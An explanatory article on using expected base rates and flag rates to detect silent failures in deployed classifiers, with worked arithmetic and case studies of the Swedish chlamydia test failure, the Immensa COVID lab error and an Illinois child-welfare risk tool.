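# Using expected base rates to detect silent failures in deployed classifiers

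## What is a silent failure, and what can the share of flagged cases reveal about it?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes. Many of the classifiers that organisations rely on give a yes or no answer, such as whether a laboratory sample carries an infection or whether a benefits claim looks doubtful. A case that the classifier puts in the positive or high-risk class is a flagged case, and the share of all cases that it flags is its flag rate. A silent failure is a fault that makes a system's outputs wrong while the system keeps running and raises no error. A classifier in daily use can fail this way, returning an answer for every case without anyone noticing that the answers have become worse.

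An operator can look for such a fault with little effort by comparing the flag rate, overall and for each group, with the rate a working classifier should show. If a region where a disease is common gets very few positive results, someone should find out why. The main advantage of this comparison is that it doesn't require the correct answer for any individual case. It rests on a few lines of arithmetic, which also determine its limits.

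### Failures that set off no alarm

Engineers who run large computer systems monitor them closely, but mostly for problems other than silent failures. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the services that run large language models, divides failures into loud and silent ones. A loud failure produces a server error, a crash or a health check timeout, and the engineer on call gets an alert. In a silent failure, the service returns a success code and passes every health check but delivers a wrong result. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes how this happens in machine learning. The incoming data change and the predictions deteriorate, while the readings for processor and memory use stay normal.

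Researchers in medical imaging use the term more narrowly. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) define a silent failure as a single wrong prediction whose confidence score is high enough to pass a filter for doubtful cases. They compared nine ways of scoring confidence on four kinds of medical image, and none reliably prevented such errors. An operator therefore cannot rely on the classifier's own confidence to reveal silent failures in the wider sense either.

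The rate of silent failure in classifiers is hard to estimate because a failure can be counted only after someone finds it. The most direct attempt at a count, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), covers only 50 incidents. Of these, 36 came from public sources such as court papers, regulatory filings and company postmortems, and 14 were composites built from anonymised company cases. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

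That percentage should carry little weight. Bajaj assigned all the labels. A second engineer reviewed 20 of the incidents and agreed on every one, but checked only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Incidents that reach a court or a regulator have usually done serious harm, so the sample over-represents severe incidents. Most of them involve language models rather than yes/no classifiers, and one, the British Post Office's Horizon system, involves accounting software. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere between roughly 37% and 68%.

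Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents in a single personal-assistant system built on language models, over eight weeks, that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing through most of the incidents, and a person reading the output eventually caught about 70% of the faults. Sixty-seven of the checks had themselves failed silently, running empty code for months. Wu could include only incidents that somebody had found and fully investigated, so the list omits any fault that is still silent.

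The larger study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), examined Microsoft's cloud. It found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7% in other services. In 14.5% of the high-severity cases that the researchers examined closely, the service returned an invalid result without any error. Neither figure is a count of silent failures, since a customer may report an obvious crash before a monitor does. Nearly half of the generative-AI services were also still in development or preview.

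So silent failures happen, some last for weeks, and people often find ones that monitors miss. These records don't establish how often deployed classifiers fail silently. If anything, they understate the problem. *FailureAtlas* points out that most deployments have nothing in place to detect a silent fault, so few such faults reach an issue tracker.

### Why accuracy is often out of reach

Silent failures are hard to catch by measuring how often the classifier is right, because this requires labels, the verified correct answers for individual cases, which are scarce in live use.

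Some labels arrive late. In an example from Prati and de Faria's *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a bank may learn only weeks later that a card payment was fraudulent. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. Other labels cost too much to collect for every case, because each one requires a biopsy or an investigator's visit. Some labels never arrive, as when a lender rejects an applicant and does not find out whether they would have repaid the loan. Prati and de Faria stress that in such settings the model's own decisions determine which labels exist, so accuracy calculated from those labels can be biased. If staff follow up only the flagged cases, they learn about false alarms but rarely about misses.

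Late labels alone can keep an alarm from going off. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a classifier that handles 300 cases a day and begins to degrade. An alarm is set to go off when precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, falls by more than 5%. It goes off soon after the degradation begins if labels are instant, but does not go off before the simulation ends if labels take months to years to arrive, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

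The flag rate has none of these problems, and it is in the system's log the same day. But it doesn't directly measure whether the classifier is right, so we need the arithmetic to relate the flag rate to correctness.

### Four outcomes and one formula

Each case given to a yes/no classifier is one of four types, depending on the classifier's output and the truth. A true positive is a positive case that the classifier flags. A false negative, or miss, is a positive case that it does not flag. A false positive, or false alarm, is a negative case that it flags, and a true negative is a negative case that it does not flag.

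Three quantities summarise these outcomes. The base rate is the share of cases in a population or group that are truly positive, whether or not the classifier flags them. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% misses one positive case in five and wrongly flags one negative case in twenty.

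Accuracy depends on the base rate as well as on sensitivity and specificity. The classifier just described is right in 93.5% of cases when the base rate is 10% and in 92% when it is 20%, even though the classifier is the same. Prati and de Faria monitor sensitivity and specificity separately, rather than a single accuracy figure, so that they don't mistake a change in the base rate for a fault in the classifier. Statisticians call it label shift when the base rate changes but sensitivity and specificity don't.

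The flag rate now follows in two steps. Positive cases make up a share of the population equal to the base rate, and the classifier flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Negative cases make up the rest, and the classifier flags a fraction of those equal to one minus its specificity. Every flag comes from one group or the other, so the two contributions add up to the whole:

**flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)**

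Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive this equation from the law of total probability in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Epidemiologists mostly use it in reverse, to estimate how many people are ill from how many tested positive. In the paper's example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study tested positive on a rapid HIV test, a flag rate of 5.3%. An earlier validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. With those values, the estimated base rate is 2.4%, less than half the flag rate, so most of the twelve positive results would be false. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because the specificity came from only 32 uninfected people. But when a condition is rare, a test can work as designed and still flag twice as many people as have it.

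An operator looking for silent failures uses the equation to calculate a group's expected flag rate from its base rate and the classifier's known sensitivity and specificity. The expected flag rate is the share of cases that a working classifier should flag in that group. The operator then compares it with the flag rate in the log. Comparing the logged rate with the base rate itself would be a mistake, as the HIV example shows.

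### A worked example

Suppose that a health service uses the classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in two regions. In region A the base rate is 10%, in region B it is 20%. The expected flag rates are:

Region A: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5%

Region B: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20, or 20%

Region A duly shows 12.5%. Region B shows 9%. If specificity has held at 95%, false alarms still account for 4 of those 9 percentage points, which leaves 5 points of true positives out of a possible 20. Sensitivity in region B has fallen to 25%. In numbers of cases:

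| Per 1,000 cases | Region A, as expected | Region B, as expected | Region B, as found (if specificity has held) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Positive and flagged | 80 | 160 | 50 |
| Negative and flagged | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| **All flagged** | **125** | **200** | **90** |
| Positive and missed | 20 | 40 | 150 |
| **Wrong outputs** | **65** | **80** | **190** |

The operator can detect the failure in region B without assuming a specificity. Even if all 90 flags were correct, the classifier would have caught only 90 of the 200 positive cases, so its sensitivity is at most 45%. That is a serious failure, provided that the base rate really is 20%. If the base rate were 5.3%, a healthy classifier would also flag 9% of cases, so the operator needs good grounds for the expected base rate before concluding that the classifier has failed.

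### Why the riskier region must have more flags

Often nobody knows the base rates with any precision, though everybody agrees on which region has the higher one. That is enough for a weaker test. Collecting the terms of the formula that contain the base rate gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + base rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is a straight line. It starts at the false-alarm rate, where the base rate is zero, and rises or falls with a slope of sensitivity + specificity − 1. A classifier is better than chance if it flags positive cases more readily than negative ones, that is, if its sensitivity is greater than one minus its specificity. This is the same as saying that the slope is positive. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who introduced the backwards version of the formula in 1978, held that a procedure deserves the name of a test only if it meets this condition, as Edwards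 and colleagues recount.

Now take two regions in which the classifier has the same sensitivity and the same specificity, and subtract one line from the other. The false-alarm term drops out:

flag rate in B − flag rate in A = (base rate in B − base rate in A) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first factor on the right is positive if B has the higher base rate, and the second is positive if the classifier is better than chance. If both are positive, region B must have the higher flag rate. With the numbers above, the difference should be 10 points × 0.75, or 7.5 points.

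The observed order is the reverse, with 9% of cases flagged in B and 12.5% in A. If the samples are large enough to rule out random variation, at least one premise must be false. Region B may not have the higher base rate, the classifier may be no better than chance, or it may work differently in the two regions. The calculation cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the reversal alone does not show that the model is broken.

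The opposite mistake is to assume the classifier works because the regions rank in the expected order. If 14% of region B's cases had been flagged, it would still have ranked above region A, but its sensitivity would have been 50% instead of the expected 80%, assuming unchanged specificity. A fault that affects both regions equally doesn't change their order as long as the classifier stays better than chance.

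### The least possible share of wrong outputs

Where the base rate is available as a number, the flag rate also puts a floor under the amount of error. True positives count towards both the base rate and the flag rate. The base rate contains the misses as well, and the flag rate contains the false alarms. Subtracting one from the other removes the true positives:

flag rate − base rate = false alarms − misses (each as a share of all cases)

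The share of wrong outputs is the share of false alarms plus the share of misses. Neither can be negative, so their sum is at least as large as the difference between them, whichever is larger. That difference equals the gap between the flag rate and the base rate, so the gap is the smallest possible share of wrong outputs. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove this as a lemma in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. It holds for any yes/no classifier, whatever its sensitivity or specificity.

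In region B the gap is 20 − 9 = 11 points, so at least 11% of outputs are wrong. At most 29% are wrong, because misses cannot exceed the 20% of cases that are positive and false alarms cannot exceed the 9% that the classifier flagged. The true share in the example is 19%, made up of 15% misses and 4% false alarms.

The floor includes errors that the classifier makes even in normal operation. In Region A, the flag rate and the base rate differ by 2.5 points while everything works as intended. To detect a change, the operator needs the expected flag rate, because the gap from the base rate gives only the minimum total error, old and new together.

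Zhao and Gordon used the lemma to prove a theorem about classifiers that flag two groups at the same rate, as some definitions of fairness require. If the groups have different base rates, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between those base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. If regions A and B had equal flag rates but base rates ten points apart, the error rate would be at least 5% in one of them. A monitoring team can use this result when it knows the difference between the base rates but not the rates themselves. The minimum is higher if the region with the higher base rate has the lower flag rate. If region B's flag rate is 3.5 points below region A's but its base rate is 10 points higher, the two error rates must add up to at least 13.5%.

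### When the errors cancel

A large gap between the share of flagged cases and the expected base rate proves that there are errors. But the classifier can also make many errors without a gap, because false alarms raise the share and misses lower it, so equal numbers of each cancel out.

Suppose the classifier in region B, where the base rate is 20%, has degraded to a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 87.5%. Out of 1,000 cases, it flags 100 of the 200 positives and 100 of the 800 negatives. The flag rate is 20%, as expected for the region and the same as before the classifier degraded. But the error rate has risen from 8% to 20%, with 100 misses and 100 false alarms.

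This is a familiar problem in quantification, the branch of machine learning that estimates how many cases in a group are positive without identifying which ones. The simplest method is to run a classifier and count the cases it flags. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes an imperfect model that predicts 1,000 positives, exactly the right number, because its false positives and false negatives cancel out. Researchers in the field regard such a match as luck. In general, counting flags gives a biased estimate of the base rate, and *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) attributes the bias to the difference between false positives and false negatives.

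This coincidence is unlikely to recur across regions with different base rates. For a given sensitivity and specificity, misses and false alarms balance at only one base rate, which is 20% for the degraded classifier. In region A, where the base rate is 10%, the same classifier flags 16.25% of cases instead of the expected 12.5%. If a classifier works equally well in two regions with known, different base rates, the two flag rates are enough to calculate its sensitivity and specificity, because the flag rate changes linearly with the base rate and two points determine a line. At base rates of 10% and 20%, flag rates of 16.25% and 20% fit only the degraded classifier, while 12.5% and 20% fit only the healthy one.

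This comparison does not detect a fault confined to region B. The share of flagged cases still matches the expected rate in both regions, 12.5% in A and 20% in B, even though one in five of region B's outputs is wrong.

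## Has an implausible total ever exposed a failing classifier?

An implausible total has exposed a failing classifier at least once, in Sweden in 2006. The classifier was a laboratory test for chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection. Laboratories call the flag rate of such a test its positivity rate. In two other well-documented cases, in England and Illinois, the totals looked just as odd, but officials acted because of other evidence.

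### A fall in infections that nobody could explain

In 2006 the hospital laboratory in Halmstad, which serves Halland county in Sweden, recorded a 25% fall in chlamydia infections. Torvald Ripa, who worked there, knew of no new prevention programme that could have caused such a drop, so he suspected that the test was missing infections. He later explained this in *Abbott RealTime PCR Test for Detection of New Variant Strain of Chlamydia*, a press text from the test's maker, Abbott, published by Technology Networks.

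The direction of the change was suspicious as well as its size. Reported cases in Sweden had been rising since the late 1990s, and nobody in Halland had reason to expect a reversal. But a fall in infections is also what a health service hopes to see. *Sweden turns the corner on chlamydia* (The Local, 8 September 2006), published a few weeks before the discovery became public, presented the national decline as good news. It credited awareness campaigns and greater use of condoms, and mentioned a theory that the bacterium was becoming less infectious. Each of these explanations assumed a real fall in the base rate, and the article did not consider that the tests might be at fault.

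*Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* describes how Ripa and his colleague Peter Nilsson checked their suspicion by running a second test alongside the Abbott one. Both were PCR tests, which copy a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to detect. A bacterium that lacks that stretch gives a negative result. The Abbott test copied part of the plasmid, a small ring of DNA that chlamydia carries apart from its chromosome. The plasmid is an attractive target because each bacterium has four to eight copies of it. The second test copied a gene on the chromosome, and 13% of the infections showed up only on that test.

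Those infections came from a variant of the bacterium that had lost 377 base pairs of its plasmid, including the whole stretch that the Abbott test copied. A widely used Roche test had its target in the same place. Both tests detected the older strain as well as before but could not detect the variant, so their overall sensitivity fell as the variant's share of infections grew. A share of 13% explains only about half of Halland's 25% fall, but the share was higher in later samples.

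### The counties that used another test

Halland's figures alone could not rule out a real decline that nobody had noticed. The national figures make that explanation much harder to defend, because some Swedish counties used a test that detects the variant. That test, from a third manufacturer, Becton Dickinson, copies a different part of the plasmid. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, compared the two groups of counties over the first six months of each year. They left out the later months because some counties changed their tests in late 2006.

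| First six months of | Abbott or Roche: positives / tests | Positivity | Becton Dickinson: positives / tests | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 11,721 / 150,080 | 7.8% | 4,262 / 54,260 | 7.9% |
| 2005 | 11,111 / 147,311 | 7.5% | 5,220 / 66,728 | 7.8% |
| 2006 | 10,236 / 152,960 | 6.7% | 3,363 / 43,189 | 7.8% |

The Becton Dickinson counties are a similar population, so their rate shows what to expect in the Abbott and Roche counties. The two groups started from almost the same rate. If a national campaign, a change in condom use or a milder bacterium had reduced infections, positivity should have fallen in both. It fell only where laboratories used a test that could not detect the variant. After adjusting for initial differences and for differences in testing between counties, Herrmann and colleagues estimated that positivity was 9.5% lower in the Abbott and Roche counties than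 in the others (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 14.1%). Counties had not been assigned their tests at random, so some local cause could have contributed. But it would have had to affect the 14 Abbott and Roche counties and not the others, and the second test in Halmstad had already shown directly that infections were being missed.

Without the number of tests, an analyst looking at the number of positives would have suspected the wrong counties. From the first half of 2005 to the first half of 2006, positives fell by 36% in the Becton Dickinson counties, where the test worked, because those counties recorded 35% fewer tests. In the Abbott and Roche counties, where the tests were failing, positives fell by only 8%, even though the number of tests rose by 4%.

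The comparison could have revealed the failure earlier. Positivity in the Abbott and Roche counties fell by 3.4% in relative terms between 2004 and 2005, more than chance would readily explain, while the other counties showed no clear change. But Herrmann and colleagues made the comparison after the failure was discovered in 2006, which happened because one laboratory refused to believe its own county's total.

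### More infections missed than the gap suggests

The table can also be used to estimate roughly how many positives were missing. The Abbott and Roche counties did 152,960 tests in the first half of 2006. At the 2004 positivity rate, those tests would have produced about 11,950 positives. The laboratories reported 10,236, so about 1,700, or one in seven of the expected positives, were missing.

Doubling that figure gives 3,400 for the whole year, well under half of the 8,000 or so undetected cases in the published estimate for 2006 that Herrmann and colleagues cite. Part of the difference is probably due to timing, because the variant was still spreading and the second half of the year was likely worse. The two figures also measure different things, since the 1,700 is a shortfall against the old positivity rate. It equals the number of missed infections only if the true share of infected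 people stayed the same.

That share almost certainly rose, because people with false negative results got no antibiotics and nobody traced their partners, so the infection spread. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, a report on a later failure in Finland, describes this as a selective advantage for the Swedish variant, because doctors treated people with the old strain but unknowingly left people with the new one untreated. In the flag-rate formula, sensitivity falls while the base rate rises, so the two changes partly cancel out. If the variant had only added new infections, without displacing any of the old strain, positivity would hardly have moved, and the laboratory in Halmstad would have had no unusual change to notice.

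In samples from late 2006 and early 2007, Herrmann and colleagues found that the variant made up between 20% and 64% of infections in eight counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests. If it already made up a quarter of infections in such counties in the first half of 2006, a rough calculation puts the true number of infections at about 13,650, compared with the 10,236 reported. The laboratories would have missed about 3,400 infections in six months, twice the visible shortfall, and the correct share of positives would have been 8.9% rather than 7.8%. A quarter may be too high for those months, since the variant was still spreading, and the exact number can't be known. But if the share was above about 14%, the laboratories missed more infections than the shortfall suggests.

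The variant's share was much lower, between 7% and 19%, in counties that used the Becton Dickinson test, which detected the variant so that doctors could treat it. This fits the idea that missed diagnoses helped it spread, but they may not be the whole explanation. Herrmann and colleagues thought the variant might have been present for longer in Dalarna, the county with the 64% share, and did not rule out that it had a biological advantage.

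When laboratories switched to tests that detected the variant, reported cases rose 45%, from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007. *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, a study from a Stockholm clinic, reports that this was interpreted as a catch-up effect, with the new tests finding infections that the old ones had missed. Case counts also rise when more people come forward for testing, so the increase isn't an exact count of the missed infections. Herrmann and colleagues attribute ectopic pregnancies and infertility to the undetected infections.

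The Finnish report cites an estimate that the variant emerged between 2000 and 2002, some four to six years before its discovery. Records from Örebro county support an early date. Laboratories there used both a Roche test and cell culture, which grows the bacterium and so does not depend on the plasmid target. From 2002, the share of positives fell each year on the Roche test and rose each year in culture. So the check worked in Sweden, but only once the variant was common enough to lower a county's total.

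A rarer variant might never have produced an implausible total. In 2019 laboratories in Finland found another chlamydia variant that escaped a different manufacturer's test. The discovery came from individual samples on which two tests disagreed, according to Weinbaum, Williams and colleagues (2020) in *Validation of an Aptima-format Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis (FI-nvCT) surveillance*. Unemo, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection*, looked for the variant in Örebro and found it in 2 of 158 positive cases, or 1.3%. Missing that share of cases would lower a positivity rate of 7.8% to 7.7%, which nobody would find implausible.

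### A low rate in a daily report

For weeks in autumn 2021, the positivity rate at a COVID-19 testing laboratory in Wolverhampton, England, was far too low. Staff circulated the figure every day, but it did not prompt the investigation. The laboratory belonged to a private company, Immensa, and processed PCR tests for NHS Test and Trace, the government's testing programme. Its staff had set the wrong threshold for the amount of virus that counts as a positive result. The UK Health Security Agency took over the programme that October, and its *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* examines the agency's own part in the failure.

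Between 2 September and 12 October, the laboratory processed 417,000 tests and reported 9,000 positives, a flag rate of 2.2%. The agency calculated that the laboratory should have found about 52,000 positives, or 12.5%, based on results from people without symptoms tested at workplaces and care homes and from people with symptoms tested at other sites. From the difference, the agency first estimated that there were 43,000 false negatives, which it later revised to about 39,000. The BBC reported on the possible deaths in *Immensa lab errors may have led to 23 Covid-19 deaths*.

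People raised the alarm after testing positive on a rapid lateral flow test and then receiving a negative PCR result. A regional health protection team logged the first such incident in Bristol on 8 September. A local authority reported a similar problem in Swindon five days later, and more reports followed from testing sites, regional teams and the public telephone line. NHS Test and Trace registered a formal incident on 22 September.

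Finding the laboratory still took almost three more weeks, largely because staff were investigating the wrong test. They could tell from the contradictory results that one test was wrong, but not which one. Officials regarded PCR as the gold standard, so they focused on the accuracy of the lateral flow tests. On 7 October epidemiologists showed that the contradictory pairs of results were concentrated in certain regions, especially the South West. On 11 October the agency traced the barcodes of specific samples to Wolverhampton, and it suspended testing there the next day, 34 days after the Bristol report.

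All this time, a daily email to staff across the programme reported the positivity rate. The Wolverhampton laboratory's rate was below 1% on most days, with a few spikes, the largest reaching 18.9% in late September. The email's commentary covered only the other two measures it reported, the share of void tests and the turnaround time. The team responsible told the investigators that it did not actively monitor positivity because the rate varied with the mix of samples. A laboratory that mostly tests people without symptoms should find fewer positives than one that tests people with symptoms, and the email combined both kinds of test in a single figure.

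This is a reasonable objection to comparing laboratories by their overall rates, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rates. The remedy is to calculate an expected rate for each source of samples, then average those rates, weighting each by its source's share of the samples the laboratory received. The agency later did something similar when it estimated how many positives were missing. Its investigators counted the unused daily figures as a missed opportunity to find the fault sooner.

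A check of the national total would have helped little. The wrong negatives were about 10% of the samples tested at Wolverhampton but only 0.3% of those tested by the whole programme, according to Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting*. They would therefore have lowered the laboratory's positive rate by about ten percentage points, but the national rate by only about a third of a point.

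An earlier warning about the same laboratory did come from an implausible rate. In February 2021, under a previous contract, Welsh officials raised a concern about an unusually high share of positives among care-home staff in North Wales who had no symptoms. NHS Test and Trace asked Immensa for an explanation and passed it on without further analysis. Public Health Wales was not satisfied and sent a more detailed report in April, but neither organisation can find a reply to it. The suspected error was in the opposite direction from the one in the autumn, and the team in charge maintained that there was no problem, so the Welsh figures don't prove that the laboratory was already failing. Someone had compared its flag rate with an expected one, but nobody established whether the difference was due to an error.

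### Probabilities that add up to too many events

A total can be implausibly high as well as low, and it can be checked even when a system gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30% turn out positive. Adding up a calibrated system's probabilities gives the expected number of positives. Suppose a system gives 900 cases a probability of 2% and 100 cases a probability of 30%. The expected total is 900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.30 = 48. If the expected total based on records from similar groups is about 15, the system's probabilities are probably too high.

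This version of the check needs no cut-off for flagging a case and no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. It also works with incomplete data. Probabilities are never negative, so the total for all cases can't be lower than the sum for the highest-scoring cases alone.

The predictions of a child-welfare tool in Illinois added up to a total far from reality. The state's Department of Children and Family Services used Rapid Safety Feedback, built by the non-profit Eckerd Connects and a company, Mindshare Technology. The Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says* described how the tool used the department's files to score each child named in an abuse allegation from 1 to 100. The newspaper obtained the scores under public records law. In passages quoted in Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017),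 it reported that the tool gave more than 4,100 children a 90% or higher probability of death or injury. For 369 of them, all under nine, the tool put the chance of death or serious injury within two years at 100%.

Taken literally, those scores imply that at least 369 + 3,731 × 0.9, or about 3,700, children would be killed or seriously injured within two years of being scored. The remaining children, more than 140,000 cases by the vendor's count, would add to that number.

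The recorded events were far fewer. WILL's *Reports Highlight Problems with Illinois' Department of Children and Family Services* gives 102 deaths between 2015 and 2017 among children who had prior contact with the department and whose deaths it reviewed for abuse or neglect. Deaths alone aren't a sufficient comparison, because the scores also covered serious injuries. Capitol Fax (2025) quotes department data, obtained by the news organisation Illinois Answers Project, that show more than 1,200 deaths and more than 3,000 serious injuries that met the criteria for an official report since July 2018. Over roughly six and a half years, that is an average of about 1,300 events every two years for the entire state.

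If the tool's scores were right, at least nine in ten of the 4,100 highest-scoring children would have died or been seriously injured. That is nearly three times the 1,300 deaths and serious injuries the whole state later recorded in a comparable time. Even if each of those 1,300 events had involved a different child from the group, only about a third of the group would have been harmed. The periods do not match, and the department's definition of a serious injury may differ from the tool's, but those differences would have to be very large to account for the gap.

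If the scores were right when the tool produced them, caseworkers must then have prevented well over 2,000 deaths and serious injuries in two years. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* gives little reason to believe they did. It criticised the department for offering no additional funds for families whose cases carried such ratings, some as high as 99%.

Eckerd Connects offered a different defence, saying that a score measured how closely a child's case resembled past cases that had ended in death or severe abuse, not the chance of that outcome. It said that it had corrected confusing wording on the department's screens, and it blamed errors in the department's data for some of the results. It also pointed out that 4,100 cases were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 it had analysed over two years.

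The first part of this defence amounts to an admission that the numbers were not probabilities. A tool may rank children sensibly by risk and still give them absurd percentages, and adding up the percentages doesn't test the ranking. The point about the 3% shows why the sum is worth calculating separately from the flag rate. A 3% flag rate would not look excessive, and is implausible only if each flag means at least 90% certainty.

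The quality of the ranking is harder to judge. The Chronicle of Social Change relayed the Tribune's findings that the alerts had overwhelmed caseworkers and that several children who died had received no high-risk score. One was Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old whose family the department had investigated at least ten times. A few such deaths don't prove the ranking was bad, since even a good tool will miss some cases. A fair test would need the number of harmed children among the 4,100 and among everyone else.

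The department ended the $366,000 programme in December 2017. The department's director, Beverly Walker, told the Tribune that the programme "didn't seem to be predicting much" (also reported by the Associated Press, 2017). She complained that the tool had failed to predict the bad cases, but did not mention the thousands of deaths and injuries that its scores implied. The inspector general did discuss the extreme ratings, but as warnings that should have led staff to ask whether a child was safe at home, when they were also a reason to ask whether the tool was working.

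## Where do the expected rates come from?

The 25% fall in infections alarmed the laboratory in Halmstad because it had its own earlier figures for comparison. Those figures came from the same test, but from years when the variant was rarer. An expected rate can expose a fault only if the same fault has not distorted it.

An operator can take an expected rate from the system's own past, a comparison group, an outside survey or registry, validation results, a group whose rate is known to be zero, or an expert's ranking of groups. Each source can reveal some faults and miss others.

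### The system's past and comparison groups

The easiest expected rate to get is the system's own flag rate from an earlier period. It is already in the log, and it needs no formula to adjust for the classifier's usual misses and false alarms because it already includes them. But a fault present from the first day is part of the baseline, so it never appears as a change.

Slow faults can also go undetected. If a flag rate falls by 2% of its value every month, it loses more than a fifth of its value in a year, but an operator who compares each month with the previous one never sees a change of more than 2%. Comparing each month with a fixed reference period would reveal the decline, but the true base rate may have changed since that period.

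A comparison group tested with a different instrument helps when the base rate changes, since a real rise or fall should affect both groups. The Swedish comparison of counties by test maker relied on this, and it worked because the other test did not share the fault. The Abbott and Roche tests both targeted the stretch of DNA that the variant had lost, so comparing Abbott counties with Roche counties would probably not have revealed the problem.

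Two working instruments can also flag different shares of the same population. At a base rate of 10%, the classifier from the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, flags 12.5% of cases. A better one, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, flags 10.8%. The operator should therefore measure the usual difference between the two rates while both instruments are known to work, then look for changes in that difference.

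### Surveys, registries and validation studies

The operator can take an estimate of the base rate from a survey or registry and use the flag-rate formula to turn it into an expected flag rate. Because the estimate doesn't depend on the classifier, it can reveal a fault that has been there from the start.

Surveys usually err by missing people. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe an extreme case in which only 29 of 58,647 respondents to a national household survey in 2000 reported using heroin at least weekly. That scaled up to about 150,000 users nationwide, roughly 16% of the number in a study for the White House drug policy office. If the larger figure is right, a perfect classifier would flag about six times as many people as the survey predicts, and an operator who trusted the survey would conclude that the classifier was raising false alarms.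 Reuter, Caulkins and Midgette, in *Heroin use cannot be measured adequately with a general population survey*, reject using such surveys to measure heroin use altogether.

A registry contains only detected cases, so if the classifier does the detecting, the registry omits the cases it misses. Sweden's count of reported chlamydia cases could not have served as an independent base rate, because some of the laboratories that supplied it used the failing tests.

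Validation results are the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, measured on labelled cases, usually before deployment. An operator can combine them with a base rate from another source to calculate an expected rate for a group that the classifier has never served. This calculation assumes that the classifier performs as well on live cases as it did in the validation study.

When positives are rare, an error in specificity changes the expected flag rate far more than an equal error in sensitivity, because almost all the cases are negative. At a base rate of 2%, a one-point error in specificity moves the expected flag rate by 0.98 points, compared with 0.02 points for sensitivity. The HIV study described earlier based its specificity of 96.9% on 32 uninfected people, 31 of whom the test classified correctly. If the test had wrongly flagged one more of them, the specificity would have been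 93.8%, and the expected flag rate at the estimated base rate of 2.4% would have been 8.4% instead of 5.3%.

### Groups with no positives, and rankings

A known-zero group contains no positives, so nobody has to estimate its base rate. Every flag is an error, and the expected flag rate is one minus the classifier's specificity. A laboratory can use blank samples, and the operator of an AI-text detector can use essays written before AI text generators existed. If a classifier with a supposed specificity of 95% flags 200 of 1,000 such cases instead of about 50, its specificity on them is only 80%.

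However, a known-zero group can't reveal misses, so a classifier that has stopped flagging anything gets a perfect result on it. The group may also be easier to classify than the negative cases in daily use, in which case the result understates the false positive rate.

An expert's ranking requires the least information. A doctor may not know how common a disease is in each of five regions but still be able to rank them from most to least affected. A ranking gives only an order, so it can't reveal that a classifier has lost half its sensitivity in every region. It is more informative with more groups, since an output unrelated to risk would match a ranking of two regions half the time but a ranking of five regions only once in 120 times.

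The main danger is that the expert's opinion is based on the same information as the classifier's output. If police officers rank neighbourhoods by crime using what they have seen on patrol, their ranking reflects where they patrolled. It would then match the output of a program that learned from the records of those patrols.

### How auditors form an expectation

Financial auditors do a similar check on company accounts, called an analytical procedure. The auditor works out what a total should be and compares it with the total the company recorded, instead of examining every invoice. The detailed rules are in *International Standard on Auditing 520 Analytical Procedures* (ISA 520), which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009.

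One of its examples is payroll. If a company has a known number of employees at fixed rates of pay, the auditor can calculate the total wage bill quite accurately without checking individual payslips. The flag-rate formula similarly predicts a total from a few quantities that the operator can establish separately.

An auditor who relies on such a comparison must first decide whether the method suits the item. The auditor must then assess how reliable the underlying data are, form an expectation, decide how large a difference from it is acceptable, and investigate any larger difference. Each of these steps is also useful for monitoring classifiers.

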